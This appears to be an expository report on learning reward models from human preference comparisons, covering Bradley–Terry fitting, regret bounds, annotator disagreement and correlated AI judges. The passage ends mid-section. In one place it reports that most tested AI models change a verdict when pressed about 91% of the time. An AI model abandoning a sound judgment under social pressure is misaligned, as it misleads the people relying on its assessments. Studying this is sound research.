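# Reward learning from inconsistent and multi-source human preferences, and what regret bounds guarantee

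## How a reward model is learned from comparisons, and what regret measures

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI system using a reward, a number that grades each attempt. For tasks such as answering a question helpfully or driving courteously, no one has a formula for this number, but people can often tell which of two attempts is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such judgments into a scoring function and then trains the system to earn high scores from it. Theorists study how quickly methods of this kind reach the best behaviour available, and state their results as regret bounds, which are limits on the total loss along the way. Most of these bounds assume that all the judgments reflect one objective, which is not true in practice.

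### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robotics and Atari games. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. One neural network learned to predict the answers, while a second learned to act in ways that scored well on those predictions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward.

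In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general instruction-following and produced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which the researchers used to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to raise that score.

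GPT-3 is long out of date, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents these three stages as the standard pipeline. It adds that production teams usually repeat the stages and keep updating the preference data and reward models. It also lists AI judges' verdicts as a common form of preference data.

A preference label records that a source judged one response better than another. The source may be an annotator, an expert, an AI judge or a hand-written rule, and M is the number of sources. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt.

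### Fitting scores to wins and losses

A label records only which response won, so training needs a rule that connects scores with wins. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic curve. A function that converts a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, as σ does, is called a link function. With the logistic curve, equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

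Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). That amounts to minimising

loss(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the compared pairs, where x is the prompt.

Suppose response A wins eight of ten comparisons with response B, and let g be the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The log-likelihood is 8 log σ(g) + 2 log(1 − σ(g)). Its slope, 8(1 − σ(g)) − 2σ(g) = 8 − 10σ(g), is zero when σ(g) = 0.8, so the fitted gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A larger gap would make the eight wins more probable, but it would make the two losses so improbable that the total likelihood would fall.

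This calculation doesn't depend on who supplied the labels. The gap is 1.39 whether one annotator picks A eight times in ten, or eight of ten annotators always pick A and the other two always pick B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accordingly describes reward learning as fitting one scalar function whose implied probabilities approximate those of a population.

With three or more responses, Bradley–Terry also restricts which combinations of preference rates are possible. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C about 78% of the time. Score gaps add, so odds multiply, and 1.5 × 2.33 gives odds of 3.5 to 1. Real preferences may not follow this rule. If A beats C only half the time, no three scores reproduce all three percentages, and maximum likelihood returns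 a compromise.

A useful reward model must also score responses that no annotator has compared. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), developers commonly build the model by taking a pretrained language model, removing its output layer and attaching a part that returns one number. If that number is a weighted sum of the model's internal features, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses being compared.

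### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every response changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind in question would reveal it. Under Bradley–Terry, only the differences in reward are identifiable, not the overall level.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. If an answer about tax law scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the comparisons alone don't establish that the tax answer is better. Developers set the level of the scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' example answers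 averaged 0.

For training a single policy the missing constant does no harm, and the objective of the last stage shows why. Developers choose the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is the policy's response and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood after imitating the example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities in π have moved away from those in π₀, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. A policy that wanders far from π₀ may find responses that score well because of errors in the reward model.

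Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which each response's probability under the best policy is its reference probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose π₀ produces A and B equally often and the reward gap is ln 4, as above. At λ = 1 the trained policy produces A 80% of the time, which happens to match the annotators' split. At λ = 0.5 the share rises to 94%, and at λ = 2 it falls to 67%. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because it multiplies both by the same factor before rescaling.

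Rafailov and colleagues used the same cancellation to train a policy directly on preference labels, with no separate reward model. Their method still relies on a preference model such as Bradley–Terry, so the meaning of the labels matters just as much.

### Regret and its notation

Regret theory usually models learning as a series of K episodes. In each episode, the learner acts, receives labels and adjusts its policy. In a game or a driving task, an episode lasts several steps, and its full sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory. For a language model, theorists often simplify the episode to one prompt and one response.

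Write V(π) for the value of a policy under some stated target, and V* for the best value that any policy can reach. If the learner uses policies π₁, π₂ and so on up to the last episode, then

Regret(K) = sum over k = 1, …, K of (V* − V(πₖ)).

Each episode adds the amount by which the policy of that episode fell short of the best one.

Theorists bound how fast this sum grows with K. An upper bound of O(√K) means that, for large K, the regret is at most some constant times √K, and a lower bound of Ω(√K) means that it is at least some constant times √K. Theorists usually prove a lower bound for every algorithm, by showing that for each one there is some problem on which its regret is at least that large. The tilde in Õ(√K) means that the bound omits factors that grow only like powers of log K.

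Whether the regret grows more slowly than K matters most. The table gives total regret for three growth patterns, with the average per episode in brackets.

| Regret | K = 100 | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln K | 4.6 (0.046) | 9.2 (0.0009) | 13.8 (0.00001) |
| √K | 10 (0.1) | 100 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.001) |
| 0.05 × K | 5 (0.05) | 500 (0.05) | 50,000 (0.05) |

If regret grows as √K, the average loss per episode is √K/K = 1/√K, which shrinks towards zero as K grows. If regret is 0.05 × K, as in the last row, the average loss stays at 0.05 however long the learning lasts. Regret(K)/K is also the expected shortfall of a policy picked at random from the K policies.

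The constants still matter in practice. In the table, the learner with linear regret has lower cumulative regret than the √K learner until episode 400. A bound in O-notation would not show this because it omits constants.

### The same policies under different targets

So far V has stood for "some stated target", but the choice of target can reverse the ranking of two policies. One natural target is the expected reward under R*, the true reward function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a win rate, which is the average probability that an ideal judge, whose preferences follow R*, would prefer the policy's trajectory to that of a fixed reference policy. In each episode, the learner's policy and the reference policy each produce a trajectory, and M sources compare the two.

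Suppose a learner can choose between two policies. Policy 1 always beats the reference by 2 reward units, so its mean advantage is 2 and its win rate under Bradley–Terry is σ(2), or 0.88. Policy 2 beats the reference by 10 units half the time and trails it by 1 otherwise. Its mean advantage is 4.5, but its win rate is the average of σ(10) and σ(−1), or 0.63. The logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so going from 2 units ahead to 10 ahead raises the chance of winning by only 12 percentage points, while going from 2 ahead to 1 behind lowers it by 61.

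A learner that settles on Policy 1 therefore has no further regret if the target is win rate, but if the target is mean reward, it loses 2.5 units in every episode and its regret grows in proportion to K. A correct theorem about one target may guarantee nothing about the other.

Small differences in a definition can have this effect. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) define one regret by scores and another by preferences, and prove that the two agree up to constant factors when scores are suitably bounded. This works because they compare policies by averaging each policy's score and then applying σ. Under that definition, Policy 2 beats the reference with probability σ(4.5), or 0.99, and ranks first. Shi and colleagues instead apply σ to each pair of trajectories and then average, which ranks Policy 1 first.

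Expected reward and win rate conflict only when there is some restriction on what the policies can do. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry, with no penalty and a free choice of response to each prompt, the policy that always gives the highest-reward response maximises both expected reward and win rate against any opponent. In the example, a learner that could keep Policy 2's good half and use Policy 1 for the rest would have a mean advantage of 6 and a win rate of 0.94, better than either policy on both measures. The learner can do this if the two halves are two kinds of prompt, but not if they come from chance events after it has acted.

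Zhang and Ranganath also argue that win rate (or a rescaled version of it) is the only evaluation that preference data support without further assumptions, since they support average reward only if Bradley–Terry holds. This is a good argument about what the data can justify, but people may want more than a high win rate. Someone may care a great deal about the difference between slightly better and vastly better, which a win rate mostly discards. In practice, researchers mix the two measures. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained InstructGPT to raise a reward and judged it mainly by how often labellers preferred its answers to a baseline model's.

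The choice of target can change how fast regret grows, as well as the ranking. Some recent theory includes the KL penalty in the target, so that regret measures the distance from the best penalised policy. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound that grows only as log K. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain the same growth from preference labels with a simpler algorithm, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) keeps the same penalised target for Bradley–Terry labels. These results do not conflict with the Ω(√K) lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, which concerns a different target. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy keeps the probability of every response within a factor of e^(1/λ) of its reference probability, so it can still produce every response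 that the reference policy can. That factor also multiplies the regret bound of Wu and colleagues, and at λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The logarithmic rate is therefore least informative where the penalty is weak and the penalised target is close to plain reward.

If no reward function underlies the preferences, expected reward is undefined. For this case, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) instead targets the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

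The reward-based targets, with or without a penalty, and the win rate of Shi and colleagues are all defined using R*. The single-objective assumption is that every label is a noisy measurement of R*, so the labels carry information about the same function used to measure regret. Shi and colleagues still measure regret against R* but let the sources deviate from it. When people want different things, it is unclear whether a single R* exists. The question for the rest of this report is what a regret bound guarantees when the labels do not come from a single objective. This includes both how fast the method approaches its target and whether that target is desirable.

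## Why preference labels disagree, and by how much

Under the single-objective assumption, annotators all want the same thing and label the same pair differently only by chance. Real annotators also disagree for other reasons, and those reasons determine how much additional data would help. Averaging many labels cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that most annotators share or reconcile opposed goals.

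To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know who gave each label. PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records this. Its participants scored responses from several language models on a scale from 1 to 100, so the scores for two responses to the same prompt give a preference label. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a participant asked who the president of South Africa is, and preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source over one that said "Jacob Zuma". In *Position*, a paper on whether labels reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to look for people who scored the same response differently on different occasions.

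### Four reasons for disagreement

A random error is a label that differs by chance from what the source's objective implies. For example, one PRISM participant scored the same response 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. It repeated the user's message word for word, an obvious failure, so Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the participant gave the 47 without reading the response properly.

A systematic deviation is a lasting gap between a source's preference probabilities and those of the intended objective. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both answers, one with access to personal facts about the user and one without. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%. AI judges with access to the same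 facts chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. Collecting more verdicts from these judges would measure this bias more precisely but would not remove it.

Preferences are plural when people disagree because they have different objectives, and none of them has made an error. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Someone who prioritizes access to research and someone who prioritizes protecting vulnerable readers could both think carefully about this prompt and still disagree.

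Some of the disagreement in *PluriHarms* follows the raters' backgrounds. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. However, these and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Most of the variation was between prompts, which left little for traits to explain. The result does not show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from values.

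Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference. One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a goal that would explain these scores. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this case from a preference that someone constructs on the spot. Another participant scored a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 one time and 54 another. That person may have seen the answer as balanced once and evasive the other time.

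These categories can be hard to tell apart. Two annotators may appear to have different values when one reads "helpful" as informative and the other reads it as emotionally supportive. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) therefore classifies disagreement by where it arises (the item, the task or the annotator). It separately classifies disagreement as systematic or random, because a model can learn only the systematic part.

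### How often people agree with each other

Agreement rates depend heavily on the question. For *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, annotators compared two models' responses to 300 prompts and could declare a tie. They agreed almost 80% of the time. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 58%, but they picked opposite ideas in only 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one annotator had a preference and the other saw a tie, so how ties are counted can substantially change the reported rate.

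Agreement is higher on narrow questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people whether a response broke a specific rule, and pairs of raters agreed 88.9% of the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. On open-ended comparisons, agreement can be close to chance. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between its annotators and researchers.

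A raw rate can also look better than it is. If one response usually wins, two judges will often agree even if neither looks at the particular case. The statistic κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports average agreement of 78% between AI judges but an average κ of only 0.39. Together, these figures imply that roughly 64% agreement would be expected by chance. For the human raters in *EUDAIMONIA*, κ was 0.76.

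Dataset builders can raise the agreement rate further by removing contested items. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that the standard release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, leaves out samples with high disagreement. The paper also examines contested comparisons by hand and finds disputes about formatting, personal taste and whether a model should refuse a request. Filtering therefore leaves fewer training examples in which people's goals may differ.

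### How often people agree with themselves

Disagreement between two people is hard to interpret without knowing how often one person gives the same answer twice. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged 75 earlier pairs again, without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, this 15-point difference could be due to chance, and the overall rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 79%.

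To see what a rate of 68% implies, suppose that a person gives their favoured answer with probability p each time, independently of what they said before. They repeat themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. Two people with the same goal and the same p would also agree with each other 68% of the time. On this task, then, 68% agreement between people would be no evidence that they want different things. Only a rate below the self-agreement rate would be. (The study counts a repeat verdict of "about the same" as a mismatch, so p may be somewhat higher.)

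### AI judges and their shared mistakes

In the same study, a language model used as a judge without further training matched the users' strong preferences 59.6% of the time. Noise in the users' choices doesn't explain a rate this low, because with self-agreement of 73.9%, the calculation above implies that a judge that always picked the user's favoured answer would match the recorded label about 85% of the time. A reward model trained on other users' labels reached 72.8%.

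AI judges do much better on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the AI judge agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other. An older paper, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time and a group of AI judges about 64% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 64% is a poor guide to current judges.

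AI judges agree with each other more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, agreement was 82.0% among AI judges and 44.0% among people, and in *TaP* it was over 90% among AI judges. This agreement is less reassuring when judges' errors are correlated, as they were in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). All nine judges gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average.

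Statisticians express this overlap as an effective number of votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred more judges of the same kind would add less than half a vote.

Those nine judges were answering questions with fixed correct answers. On preference data, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones in its main test, 3.36 on the preference dataset UltraFeedback, and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. An "error" here is a departure from the dataset's reference label, so judges who shared a reasonable view that the reference labels didn't reflect would also appear to err together. If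 the judges are wrong, though, their shared error is a systematic deviation that a majority vote will preserve.

Individual AI judges are not fully consistent either. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on significance and clarity only 72% to 76% of the time when the order of the two ideas was reversed. Wu tested fifteen models after they had made a choice. Nine almost always objected when the experimenter calmly attributed to them a choice they had not made, but when explicitly pressed to change a verdict, the typical model did so about 91% of the time.

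### Labels that may not express a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether labels are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a long tradition of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract political question, but they expect the problem to be worst for judgments about values, such as whether advice is appropriate or an answer is politically neutral.

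A study of PRISM found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same response scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers judged that 25 of these reflected no preference, 14 a preference constructed on the spot, four a measurement failure and one a genuine but unsettled view. Because they kept only cases with large gaps, these numbers don't show how common such labels are. The paper's broader estimates don't settle this either. The main text reports only that more than 5% of annotators show large inconsistencies, while an appendix reports gaps of at least 15 points in 54.9% of the pairs of similar PRISM items compared. The classification is also partly circular because content type was one of the criteria, so it is not surprising that inconsistent scores for greetings and thanks were all classified as "no preference".

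The *PluriHarms* ratings allow a different test of consistency, because some of the prompts make nearly the same request in different words. Among pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. These raters had passed attention checks, so simple carelessness is a less likely explanation. But there were only three such pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

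Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, in another analysis of the *PluriHarms* data. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half flipped those 17 labels, and draws from the less consistent half flipped 11, or 7.3%. The paper's headline figure for filtering is 18.6%, which appears to be the sum of the two percentages, but only the first comes from removing inconsistent raters.

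The measure of inconsistency can also count people as inconsistent for distinguishing carefully between mild and serious privacy risks. No one in *PluriHarms* rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering moves the result towards stricter raters, whether or not it removes noise.

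In Wu's experiment with people, the page that asked participants to justify their choice showed them the response they had rejected, described as the one they chose, on four trials each. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's link with Venus, then praised the accuracy of a substituted answer that called Lucifer a planet. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence of a stable preference, although missing a swap doesn't prove that someone had no preference when choosing, and some of the written reasons still fitted the original choice.

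Variation alone doesn't make a label worthless. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating this person the same as someone who has no view, or whose answer depends on wording that the reward model should ignore.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

If two randomly chosen annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, the annotators may all share one objective and each choose the answer it favours 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Or they may make no errors but belong to two groups with opposed goals, one with 84% of the annotators and the other with 16%. Two annotators then agree only when they come from the same group, which again has probability 0.84² + 0.16².

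| | One objective, 16% random error | Opposed groups of 84% and 16%, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the more popular response | 84% | 84% |
| Two annotators agree | 73% | 73% |
| One annotator gives the same answer twice | 73% | 100% |
| An annotator in the minority on one pair is in the minority on another | 16% | 100% |

When each pair has one anonymous label, a Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap whether individual annotators are inconsistent or different annotators disagree, as in the earlier example of eight wins in ten. Repeated labels from the same annotator distinguish the two cases. Labels on different pairs also do so if each label identifies its annotator, but the pairs must involve the same conflict of goals, because people who disagree about refusals may agree about formatting.

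Real data probably contain both error and disagreement, and asking annotators the same question twice can help measure each. If annotators repeat their own answers 82% of the time, the formula implies an error rate of 10%. Two annotators with the same goal and that error rate would also agree 82% of the time. If different annotators actually agree 73% of the time, and everyone makes errors equally often, about 7.5% of them must have the opposite goal. Correcting for unreliable annotators can address the errors but not the difference in goals.

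Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave around people, repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant to separate personal preference from noise. Twenty repeats measure one person's consistency only to within about 20 percentage points, but pooling the repeats of 100 people measures their average consistency to within about 2 points. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that checking annotators against their own repeated labels often measures their quality better than checking them against experts, especially when preferences are close to evenly split.

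Having annotators label the same comparison repeatedly doesn't distinguish systematic deviations from differences in goals. An annotator who picks longer answers out of habit and one who values detail may give identical labels every time. Researchers can expose some habits by reversing the order of the responses or rewording the question. But whether a consistent preference for longer answers is a bias depends on what the labels are for.

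### Whether a label can be wrong

A label can be an error only if there is a correct answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can have. They can be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They can provide evidence that helps establish a fact, either about the response itself (whether it is true) or about what a community thinks of it. They can also be an authority, a representative sample of the public with some standing to decide how the system should behave.

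Suppose 84 of 100 annotators call a response acceptable and 16 call it offensive. If the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, the designers can read the response and overrule either group. If they are providing evidence about community opinion, the split itself is the finding, and neither group is mistaken. If they have the authority to decide, the 84 may win under majority rule, but that doesn't show that the 16 were wrong. On a question of fact, however, the larger group is probably correct when annotators are right more often than not and err independently.

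The single-objective assumption fits when labels serve as extension or as evidence about facts. R* can then represent the designers' preferences or an independent standard, and disagreement can count as noise. Coyne similarly argues that agreement rates are a reasonable check on quality in those two roles, but that there is no reason to expect high agreement from people who represent a divided population. The imperfection budget of Shi and colleagues, which limits a source's total deviation from the ideal preference probabilities, also assumes that an ideal exists.

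Coyne argues that annotators can have authority even though designers write the questions and decide how to combine the answers, because institutions often delegate decisions to bodies they created, as governments do with independent agencies. For annotators to have this authority, they must be a random or representative group, and the designers must consent to be bound, which they seldom do explicitly. He recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For example, a developer could treat labels on factual accuracy as evidence and labels on compliance with company policy as an extension of its own judgment.

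The annotators' role also determines how much the critique by Ghafouri and colleagues matters. An annotator who applies a company's policy correctly doesn't need a personal preference. If the labels are supposed to convey the annotators' own values, a missing preference is a serious problem. But filtering also has a drawback, because in *PluriHarms* it would remove the raters who tend to be more permissive. This may be acceptable when estimating a fact, if those raters are also less accurate. When the annotators have authority, it takes away the votes of people who disagree with the rest.

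## Regret bounds when every label reflects one objective

If every label reflects R* with purely random error, a learner that chooses which responses people compare can keep its regret to roughly √K. The standard proof comes from bandit theory, which studies problems where a learner gets feedback only on the options it tries. Most later results for RLHF change one step of this proof.

### The proof for a linear reward

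Suppose d numbers, called features, summarise each response, and R* is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights θ*. In each episode, the learner receives a prompt and picks a response, which an annotator compares with a fixed reference response to the same prompt. Let zₖ be the features of the learner's response in episode k minus those of the reference response. Under Bradley–Terry, the learner's response wins with probability σ(θ*·zₖ). The learner aims to maximise expected reward.

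Step 1: build a confidence set. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate of the weights, and the learner keeps it together with all other weights that fit the past labels almost as well. With one feature and 100 comparisons at z = 1, for example, 73 wins give an estimated weight of about 1, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.45. After 10,000 comparisons with the same win rate, the interval is a tenth as wide. With several features, the set is narrow in directions that many comparisons have tested and wide in the others. Its width in direction z is proportional to

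wₖ(z) = √(zᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ z), where Σₖ = I + z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁ᵀ.

The matrix Σₖ adds up the directions tested so far, starting from the identity matrix I. With high probability, the set contains θ* in every episode, and the values of the reward gap θ·z for any two of its members differ by at most 2b·wₖ(z). The radius b grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors.

In step 2, the learner acts optimistically by picking the response that scores highest under the most favourable weights in the set, θ̃ₖ. Because θ* is also in the set, the optimistic estimate θ̃ₖ·zₖ is at least as large as the true advantage of the best response over the reference.

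Step 3 bounds the regret of one episode. The regret is the best response's true advantage minus θ*·zₖ, so by step 2 it is at most θ̃ₖ·zₖ − θ*·zₖ. Both weight vectors are in the set, so this difference is at most 2b·wₖ(zₖ). The regret can be large only when the chosen response lies in a poorly tested direction, and the resulting label then narrows the set in that direction.

Step 4: add up the widths. Suppose each comparison tests a single feature and each feature gets K/d comparisons. The width at a feature's nth test is 1/√n, so one feature's widths add up to about 2√(K/d), and all d features together give about 2√(dK). With d = 10 and K = 10,000, the exact sum is 618. For arbitrary directions, the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the squared widths to about d log K, which in turn limits the sum of the widths to about √(dK log K). Multiplying by the radius gives

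Regret(K) = Õ(√d · √(dK)) = Õ(d√K).

Without constants and logarithms, the bound for ten features over 10,000 episodes is 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. Over 1,000,000 episodes it is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total regret cannot exceed K, so the bound is uninformative until K exceeds d². With ten features, that threshold is only 100. But the language models that Liu and colleagues list as a basis for reward models have hundreds or thousands of features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096, which puts the threshold at about 17 million. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts yielded at most 1.2 million comparisons. Reward models do learn from fewer labels than the threshold, probably because a network's features overlap so much that the effective number is far smaller.

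### Where each assumption enters

| Assumption | Step | How the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| There is one true reward R* | 1, 3 | The labels narrow the set around the same θ* that defines regret |
| R* is in the model class (realisability) | 1, 2 | The set can contain θ* only if θ* is among the candidates, and optimism depends on its being there |
| The link function is known | 1 | The learner converts win rates into reward gaps |
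| Labels are independent | 1 | Random errors cancel at the rate that the radius b presumes |
| The labelling process is fixed | 1, 4 | Old and new labels measure the same θ*, so the learner can pool them |

The same win rate can imply different reward gaps depending on the link function. An 80% win rate means a gap of 1.39 under the logistic curve but 0.84 under the normal curve, another common choice. For a 99% win rate, the gaps are 4.60 and 2.33. Because the ratio between the two gaps changes with the win rate, a learner with the wrong link misjudges both the scale of the rewards and how a large advantage on one prompt compares with a small advantage on another.

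The learner can use old labels to choose new comparisons without violating the independence assumption. The proof requires only that, once a pair is chosen, the error in its label cannot be predicted from earlier errors. Correlated judges violate this requirement. In the study described earlier, nine AI judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones, so a confidence set that treated all nine as independent would be about half as wide as it should be.

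A learner can't detect such failures from the widths. The formula for wₖ contains the pairs that people compared but not their labels, so the widths shrink at the same rate whether or not θ* is in the set. If annotators consistently favour the wrong feature, the set shrinks around the wrong weights, and the learner's regret can grow in proportion to K. Bounds that allow for corrupted labels or deviating sources have to account for this extra error.

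### Reward functions that are not linear

For other reward functions, d no longer measures how hard it is to explore. Theorists often replace it with the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. The idea is to ask how far two candidate reward functions can disagree about a new pair of responses when they have agreed about the old ones. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, define the uncertainty of a new pair as

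U = max of |g₁ − g₂| / √(ξ + sum over past pairs of (g₁ − g₂)²).

Here g₁ and g₂ are a pair's reward gaps under two candidate functions, ξ is a positive constant, and the maximum is over all candidate functions. The eluder dimension, d_E, is the largest possible sum of U² over K episodes, with each episode's term capped at 1. For linear rewards, U is at most a constant times the width wₖ, so d_E is about d log K.

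The rest of the proof carries over. If the class contains N candidate functions, the squared radius is about log(NK), and summing the widths gives regret of roughly √(d_E · log N · K), ignoring further logarithmic factors. A linear class behaves as if log N were about d, which explains the second factor of √d.

log N and d_E can be very different. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 responses has reward 1, and the others and the reference response have reward 0. There are then 1,000 candidate functions, so log N is only 6.9 and the class is easy to fit. But trying a wrong response rules out just one candidate, so the learner may have to try nearly all of them, and d_E is about 1,000 or more.

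Optimism is also hard to compute. The learner has to find the most favourable function in the set in every episode. Wu and colleagues note in their paper on greedy sampling that this is typically infeasible outside simple cases such as short lists of options and linear rewards. The proof therefore applies to an algorithm that no one can run exactly with a large neural network.

### The cost of a wide reward range

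The dropped constants include the range of the rewards, which can matter more than d. When one response is much better than the other, it nearly always wins, so the label reveals little about the size of the gap. In the proof, the radius b contains a factor of 1/(smallest slope of the link function). For the logistic curve, this factor is 5 when the largest gap is 1, 150 when it is 5, and 22,000 when it is 10. At a gap of 10, the worse response wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a thousand labels are hardly enough to distinguish a gap of 8 from one of 12.

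Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that for some optimistic algorithms this is a real limitation that a better proof would not remove. They begin with VPO, which draws both responses from its current policy and favours responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed comparison policy.

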